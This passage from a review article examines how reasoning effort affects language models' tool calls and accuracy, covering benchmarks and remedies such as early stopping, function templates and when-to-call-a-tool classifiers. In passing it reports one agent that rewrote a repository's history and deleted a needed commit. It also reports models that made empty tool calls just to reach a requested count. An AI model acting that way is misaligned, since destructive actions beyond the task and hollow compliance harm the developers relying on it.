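*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 210 data-analysis tasks for an invented food-delivery company. All seven GPT-6 and Claude models tested at several effort levels scored higher with each increase in effort. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 32.6 points out of 100 at low effort to 59.5 at extra-high, and GPT-6 Astra from 33.3 to 51.8. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max, Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each dropped by less than 2 points at one of the increases,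 but the researchers do not attribute these drops to effort. They suspect that, in runs with many tool calls, models lose track of the objective amid the returned data. That would be a form of abandonment, but they did not measure it.

Reconsidering a settled answer can make a model lose a detail such as an order number, but it can also correct a mistake. In one reported case, GPT-6.1 Sol had to work out which customers were members when they received an offer. At extra-high effort, it first relied on contract dates and filed a note describing that rule. It then checked the rule against 198,230 orders and found 1,057 that didn't fit. It changed the rule twice, replaced the note and produced the right table. It got the task wrong at every lower effort level.

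Visual tasks show less consistent gains. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images. On the same 200 questions, going from low to high effort raised a Sol model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of 125 interactive puzzles, more effort helped only some of four models. Across ten models at medium effort, those that thought more scored lower, but this doesn't show that thinking hurt them. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, used only 319 thinking tokens per attempt, perhaps because the puzzles were easy for it.

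### The comparisons side by side

The table lists these results alongside earlier ones. Changes are in percentage points unless marked otherwise, and a range covers all the models in the row.

| Source | Models | Task and sample | How thinking was added | Change in score | Abandonment observed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Six, including GPT-5 | 800 factual questions | Switch | −0.6 to +21.3 | Nothing in the prompt to abandon |
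| Li and Huang | Two DeepSeek V4 models | 3,000 Bazi questions | Switch | +1.4 and +6.7 | No |
| *ToolSearcher* | Three Qwen models | 765 tool searches | Switch | −19.3 to −3.5 (F1, which combines missed and wrong functions) | No |
| *CT0* | Two large models | 171 security subtasks | Switch | 0.0 and +0.6 | No |
| Senthil Kumar | Five sizes of Qwen3 | 541 prompts with rules | Switch | −3.5 to −0.6 | Broken rules counted, but not why |
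| Żywot and colleagues | Five Qwen3 models | 165 GAIA questions | Switch | −4.2 to +6.1 | Single cases, no count |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 296 requests, unsuitable tool | Switch | Hallucinations +20.6 | Mixed with misuse of listed tools |
| Sun and colleagues | Seven | 89 terminal tasks | Off to highest effort tested | −5.6 to +31.5 | No |
| Tomitsuka and colleagues | Seven GPT-6 and Claude models | 210 data tasks | Low to extra-high effort | +6.1 to +32.3 (out of 100) | No |
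| Hildenbrand and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 runs, conflicting tables | Higher effort | No change | Used only the wrong table: 4 → 2 runs |
| Li, Oh and colleagues | Six | 115 Retail tasks | Forced call | −30.4 to −0.9 | No, less disclosure |
| Li, Oh and colleagues | Six | 50 Airline tasks | Forced call | −38.0 to +3.8 | No, less disclosure |
| Gema and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 | 2,500 questions with probability distractors | Requested length | About −10 to −15 | No, distraction |
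| Qi | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 BFCL tasks | Prompt, 256 tokens | −19.0 | Invented functions: 3% → 18% |
| Wang and Sang | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 programming problems | Prompt | Not comparable | Calls to an unlisted function: 23 → 59 |

Averaging the rows would not be meaningful, because researchers chose some of these tasks expecting thinking to fail on them, and the small Qwen models are far more common in the table than in real use. The table omits the "context confusion" figures from *IndustryCode* because that label mostly covers a different error.

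Three rows count something close to abandonment. The two large increases come from small, older models without a thinking mode, and the change for GPT-5.6 Terra is too small to interpret. No row combines a current model, a real on/off switch for thinking and a check of each argument against the value the user supplied.

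## What reduces the problem, and what the remedies reveal

Most remedies for overthinking aim to save tokens or raise accuracy, and researchers have rarely checked whether they also make a model use the information it was given. The clearest exceptions are in Li, Shi and Li's conflict experiments, where a separate answer call or a newly written trace restored answers that the old trace had displaced. A remedy can still be evidence about a cause. For example, stopping models earlier should help if they overwrite correct tool calls, and a better decision about when to search should help if they search too readily.

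### Stopping when the model is nearly ready to stop

Nobody can use oracle stopping in practice, because it needs the right answer to choose the stopping point. Song and colleagues therefore built ThinkBrake, which relies on the model's own probabilities. At the end of each sentence in the trace, it compares two tokens: the most probable one that would continue the reasoning, and the one that ends the thinking. It stops the reasoning when

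log(p(top continuation) / p(end of thinking)) ≤ τ,

where log is the natural logarithm and τ is a threshold, set to 0.1 for the Qwen3 models. Suppose the best continuation has a probability of 0.40 and the end token 0.37. The logarithm of 0.40/0.37 is about 0.08, so ThinkBrake stops the model. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 the logarithm is about 2.2, and the model continues. A threshold of 0.1 amounts to stopping once ending is at least 90% as probable as the best continuation.

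The ratio matters because if the two probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01, they differ by only 0.03, even though the model is four times as likely to continue. Song and colleagues also tried a version that used the difference, but it stopped models while they were still uncertain, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy on the multi-parallel tasks in the older part of BFCL fell from 90.5% to 42.5%.

With the ratio, the results on tool tasks are mixed. The averages in the middle columns cover six groups of tasks from BFCL and Meta-Tool. The last column, calculated from the printed scores, leaves out the two small groups from the newer part of BFCL:

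| Model | Full trace | ThinkBrake | Thinking tokens | Change without the two small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 84.3% | 86.6% | −22.6% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.6% | 79.0% | −10.7% | −0.3 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2% | 75.8% | −12.4% | +1.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.8% | 76.3% | −7.0% | +1.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 51.2% | 46.5% | −14.3% | −3.8 points |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 78.8% | 79.2% | −2.0% | −0.9 points |

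The average rose for two models and fell for four, but three of those changes reverse when the small groups are excluded. More than half of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's gain comes from two tasks in one of those groups. The loss for DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model distilled from R1, is harder to dismiss because its accuracy on the older parallel tasks fell from 52.5% to 42.0%, a drop of about 21 tasks in 200.

This is weak support for the view that models overwrite correct calls, but it is not strong evidence against it either, because ThinkBrake stops much later than the oracle. On the older parallel tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached 95.5% with ThinkBrake, close to the oracle's 96.0%. On the multi-parallel ones, it stayed at 90.5%, while the oracle reached 95.5%. ThinkBrake removed 27% to 28% of the thinking tokens in these two groups and the oracle removed about 90%, so ThinkBrake would not recover a correct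 call that the model overwrote early in its trace.

In mathematics, the same model's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 67.2% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 76.2% to 62.8% on the 2025 problems. Song and colleagues argue that ThinkBrake did not stop too soon, because it let the model write more tokens on average than the oracle did. They blame flawed reasoning that follows a correct solution but comes before ThinkBrake acts. But full traces would contain that flawed reasoning too, and they ended with the right answer more often. The reasoning that ThinkBrake cut off must therefore have helped, perhaps by letting the model recover, as Zhou and colleagues' models did after a false correction.

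Training can also produce these savings. Song and colleagues used 1,300 pairs of traces from mathematics problems to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking to prefer the shortened traces. They used the preference method that Yin and colleagues had tried as a remedy for invented tools. On tool tasks, the trained model used 10% to 24% fewer thinking tokens, and its accuracy changed by about a point at most. Much of its earlier thinking was evidently verbose rather than harmful.

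All these scores count whole calls as right or wrong, so they can't be used to tell whether ThinkBrake ever preserved a value that the user had supplied. The method also needs the model's token probabilities and a visible end to the thinking, so outsiders can't apply it to models that hide their reasoning.

### Naming the function first

Qi found that a little reasoning helped small models mainly by steering them to the right function. The proposed remedy makes that step explicit with a template that the model fills in before it writes the call:

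```
Function: [function name]
Key args: [argument=value, ...]
```

The prompt ends just after "Function:", so the first thing the model writes is a name. The whole template takes at most 30 tokens. These are the results on the same 200 BFCL tasks as before:

| Reasoning before the call | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Invented functions, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 40.5% | 3.0% |
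| Free, 16 tokens | 71.5% | 84.5% | under 1% |
| Free, 32 tokens | 64.0% | 82.5% | 2.5% |
| Template, up to 30 tokens | 64.0% | 83.0% | 0.0% |

The template was no more accurate than free reasoning of about the same length, and 16 tokens of free reasoning did better than either. The template's advantage is that the final calls contained no invented functions. Qi overstates this by calling it a structural guarantee, because the model can still write an unlisted name after "Function:". The smaller model did so once in 200 tasks and the larger one three times. Compared with 32 tokens of free reasoning, the template removed five invented functions in 200 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

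The template is one of the few remedies with a measured effect on something close to abandonment, since the prompt lists the available functions. Writing down the key arguments first did not make them more accurate, however, and an order number would be an argument. With the template, neither model ever chose the wrong function, so the smaller model's failures, on 36% of the tasks, must all be wrong arguments or unreadable calls. With 32 tokens of free reasoning instead, 32% of its calls had wrong arguments.

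With the larger model, the template also scored well above the 63.5% that Qi recorded when restricting the model to listed names. Most of that gap exists because the restriction lowered the score, since free reasoning without it scored 82.5%. Qi instead credits the gap to the structured reasoning.

The template replaces long reasoning rather than fixing it. It suits models without a thinking mode, and Qi expects models trained to reason may do best with budgets well above 32 tokens.

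### Choosing a mode before thinking begins

If thinking helps on some tasks and hurts on others, the ideal remedy would turn it on only where it helps. In Qi's test, choosing perfectly between no reasoning and 32 tokens of reasoning for each task would have raised the smaller model's accuracy from 64.0% to 74.0%. Qi tried to make this choice using the model's uncertainty about which function to call, measured before any reasoning, but no cut-off did better than always using 32 tokens.

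In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for deciding, before the trace begins, whether to let a model think or to fill its thinking block in advance, as Zhu and colleagues did. They tested three models distilled from R1 on mathematics and science questions. Some methods ask the model a question, while others use internal signals, such as how spread out the model's probabilities are when it writes a trial answer.

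The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, where thinking helps a great deal. The last column is a calculation of the accuracy to expect if a method skipped thinking on the same share of questions but picked them at random:

| Method | Thinking skipped | Accuracy | Expected from random skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Never think | 100% | 19.2% | 19.2% |
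| Ask the model how confident it is | 54.5% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Ask for trial answers and see if they agree | 53.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% |
| Ask the model whether it needs to reason | 20.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 6.6% | 47.0% | 45.6% |
| Probability of the trial answer | 4.0% | 47.0% | 46.4% |
| Spread of probability over the trial answer | 26.8% | 48.0% | 39.9% |

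The three methods that question the model did no better than random skipping. The method based on the spread of probability did much better, saving 21% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

However, Tan and colleagues found that the internal signals were unstable. On the same questions, the trained classifier skipped thinking 26.8% of the time for the smallest model, 6.6% for the middle one and 90.4% for the largest. The choice hardly mattered for the largest model, which wrote 6,576 tokens on average with its thinking block filled in advance and 6,690 when it thought normally, with about the same accuracy. It evidently went on reasoning in its visible answer, as the models in Zhu and colleagues' test often did.

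These questions involved no tools and no supplied documents, so the study is about the cost of thinking and the accuracy of the answers.

### Deciding when to call a tool

A similar choice arises with tools. Sun, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called When2Tool, in which a tool is always available but the model doesn't always need it. The tasks cover arithmetic, factual knowledge and following a procedure step by step, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to name the capital of France, and a hard one might be to give a fact about an invented place, which only the tool can supply.

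Without special instructions, the six models tested made about one call per task or more. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls. The researchers then tried to reduce the calls with different prompts. These are the average changes across the six models:

| Method | Tool calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: use tools only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 points | −1.9 points |
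| Prompt: tools are expensive, use them sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 points | −11.1 points |
| The same prompt, with reasoning about the need first | −1.00 | −19.7 points | −29.3 points |
| Internal signal | −0.48 | −1.7 points | −0.8 points |

The mild prompt to make fewer tool calls changed almost nothing. The stronger one reduced necessary calls along with unnecessary ones, which did the most damage on hard tasks. Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool made this worse, partly because the two Llama models described tool calls without making them. When they were asked to reason but not to make fewer calls, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B.

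The last row uses the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it has written anything. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on 900 training tasks without tools and record which ones it fails. Those are the tasks for which it needs a tool.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict this from the internal activity.
3. For a new task, start the model's response with a short sentence that matches the prediction, stating either that it can answer directly or that it needs a tool, and let the model continue.

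Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier ranks them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence, so the researchers had to force these models into the format of a direct answer or a tool call. In a separate test with real search tasks, the method cut search calls by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

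Sun, Liu and colleagues conclude that models already represent internally whether they need a tool but don't act on it. The classifier may instead be detecting simpler features of the question, such as very long numbers. Either way, the information was available before any reasoning, and the models used it poorly when they reasoned.

This finding is compatible with those of another study, because the two predict different things. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* found that unnecessary calls were hard to predict at the end of the prompt and much easier to predict after thinking. Whether a task needs a tool depends on the task and the model's ability, while a needless call may depend on what the model writes in its trace. Together, the studies suggest that a model can start with a good basis for the decision and lose it while thinking, though no experiment has tracked both signals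 through the same traces.

When2Tool measures needless calls, which are only the first of the shop assistant's mistakes. It counts a call as needless when the model could manage without the tool, for instance by recalling a fact. The shop assistant's search was needless because the user had already typed the order number, and the classifier would have to learn a different distinction to catch that.

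### Retrying at high effort after a verified failure

Another way to avoid unnecessary thinking is to begin with little and add more only after a failure. Sun, Kwon and colleagues, who compared effort levels on terminal tasks, tested this with all eight of their models. The agent first works at its lowest reasoning level. If an outside check finds that it failed, it tries again at the highest level. These are the results on Terminal-Bench for three models whose costs also fell:

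| Model | Always highest effort | Low first, then highest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

(The scores in the first two rows are slightly higher than those given earlier, apparently because this comparison leaves out one task.)

All eight models solved more tasks this way than at their highest effort alone, which is expected because a task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. A fair comparison would give the models two attempts at the highest effort and the same outside check. Without that comparison, the extra successes are not evidence that high effort caused any failures. They may come simply from the second attempt, just as choosing the least overthought of several runs improved o1's results without changing how it thought.

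The median model's cost fell by 25.3% on AIME problems, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on software bugs, even with both attempts included, which shows that many tasks didn't need high effort. On Terminal-Bench, though, costs fell for only four of the eight models.

Letting the model choose its own effort level from the task description was not consistently better than choosing at random. Tan and colleagues also found that the models they tested were bad at judging in advance whether they needed to think.

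The model's own checking cannot replace the outside check either. At higher effort, agents verified their work more often whether or not they succeeded. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 failed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, its average number of verification steps rose from 4.3 to 5.5. GLM-5.2 passed one task at lower effort. At its highest effort, it did more checking on the same task but also rewrote the project's history and removed a commit that it should have kept.

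Retrying also works only when a failed attempt does no lasting harm. That is true of a mathematics problem and often of code in a test environment. But if the shop assistant cancels the wrong order, the check comes too late. To prevent this, the program would have to compare the order number in the call with the one in the user's message before running the call.

### Steering towards action

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, push agents to use more tools, which is almost the opposite of When2Tool's approach. They built a program for running coding agents from many companies. They think an agent that reasons for too long starts to assume things about its environment that it could look up, which leads to badly grounded tool calls and skipped checks. Their prompts therefore encourage the agent to reason just enough to choose the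 next action and then to gather evidence.

The best wording depended on the model. For Claude models, asking for a specific number of tool calls worked well, such as a target of more than 50 or an ideal count of 100, although the exact figure didn't matter. Gemini and Grok models often responded to the same prompt by making empty calls until they reached the target, so the researchers told them "You should use tools as much as possible" instead.

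Agents running in this program matched or beat the published scores in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. But the program also gives models clearer error messages, safer editing tools and tools in a format suited to each model, so it's unclear from the scores how much the push towards action contributed.

The approach makes sense for software, where the agent has to get the facts from files and test results. In the shop example, the decisive fact is already in the prompt, so a target of 50 tool calls would only encourage the assistant to look up orders. Either more searching or less can therefore be a reasonable remedy, depending on where the information is.

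#### The "think" tool

In an older experiment, from 2025, Anthropic tried to improve the timing and content of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking by giving it a "think" tool, which let the model pause between actions and write down a thought. Extended thinking at that time happened before the model began its response, while the tool let it consider new information, such as search results.

On the Airline tasks of τ-bench, the model succeeded on 37.0% of attempts with neither extended thinking nor the tool, and on 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Extended thinking and the tool without those examples scored about the same, better than the model with neither but clearly worse than the tool with the examples. On the easier Retail tasks, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%.

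Much of the Airline gain must come from the examples, since the tool helped much less without them. Anthropic did not report results for extended thinking with the same examples, so the comparison can't show that thinking in the tool works better than extended thinking. It does suggest that guiding a model on what to think about can matter more than giving it room to think.

By contrast, Li, Oh and colleagues found that a similar function lowered nearly every score on the same kinds of task. Their agents had to call the function before every action, while Claude could choose when to use it. This requirement is a likely explanation for the different results, but the models also differed.

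τ-bench agents receive long policies in their prompts, and better reasoning about those policies may well have made Claude follow rules that it would otherwise have ignored. The scores count completed tasks, however, and not the rules that the model followed or broke. The comparison is also out of date. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking, which can now take place between tool calls, and recommends it over the separate tool in most cases.

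### Advice to developers

Anthropic currently advises developers to tune effort for each task. Its developer guide, *Effort*, recommends starting at "high" with Claude Fable 5.2, because that level already provides most of the gain in capability. The "max" level costs more than the one below it, often for only a small gain. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to "medium", one level below the default for earlier Opus models.

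The guide warns of overthinking only for older models. The "max" setting can cause overthinking on Claude Opus 4.7 in some tasks that require structured output or less intelligence, and the same guidance covers Opus 4.8. A tool call is a kind of structured output, so the warning fits the losses described in earlier sections, but Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't describe what goes wrong.

Other parts of the guide suggest the opposite. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, Anthropic recommends "high" for strict instruction following. At "low", the model is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. This would be bad advice if thinking generally made models lose their instructions. For Opus 4.7 at "low", the guide suggests adding an explicit checklist when a task has several parts, which restates the requirements without asking the model to think more.

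Effort also affects tool calls, so testing thinking alone requires another control. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes thinking before the first response but allows it between tool calls. A tester could use it to find out whether the model starts to lose information from the prompt during initial planning or after a tool returns results.

Advice for one company's models may not suit another's, because effort levels work in different ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues list several:

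- OpenAI's open gpt-oss models learned in training to follow a word in the prompt that states the effort level.
- Qwen3 keeps to a thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning when the budget runs out.
- Kimi K3's training penalised it for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, including the tokens in its tool calls.

A low thinking budget on Qwen3 is therefore a crude form of early stopping because it cuts the trace off wherever it happens to be, whereas a low reasoning level on gpt-oss makes the model plan a shorter trace from the start. If only one of them restored a lost order number, that would be evidence about whether the harm comes from the end of a long trace or from how the model starts reasoning.

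Turning thinking off completely can cost more than keeping it at low effort. GPT-5.6 Luna was 4.58 times as expensive without thinking as at low effort, because it took more steps and had to reread a growing history at each one.

When Claude thinks too often, Anthropic advises developers to lower the effort level first and change the prompt only if that isn't enough. A prompt can tell the model to answer directly when in doubt, and a single message can end with "Answer directly without deliberating." Anthropic recommends testing such wording on a sample of real requests and comparing how often the model thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good the answers are. This comparison would reveal changed order numbers only if the developer's quality measure checks the arguments of each call.
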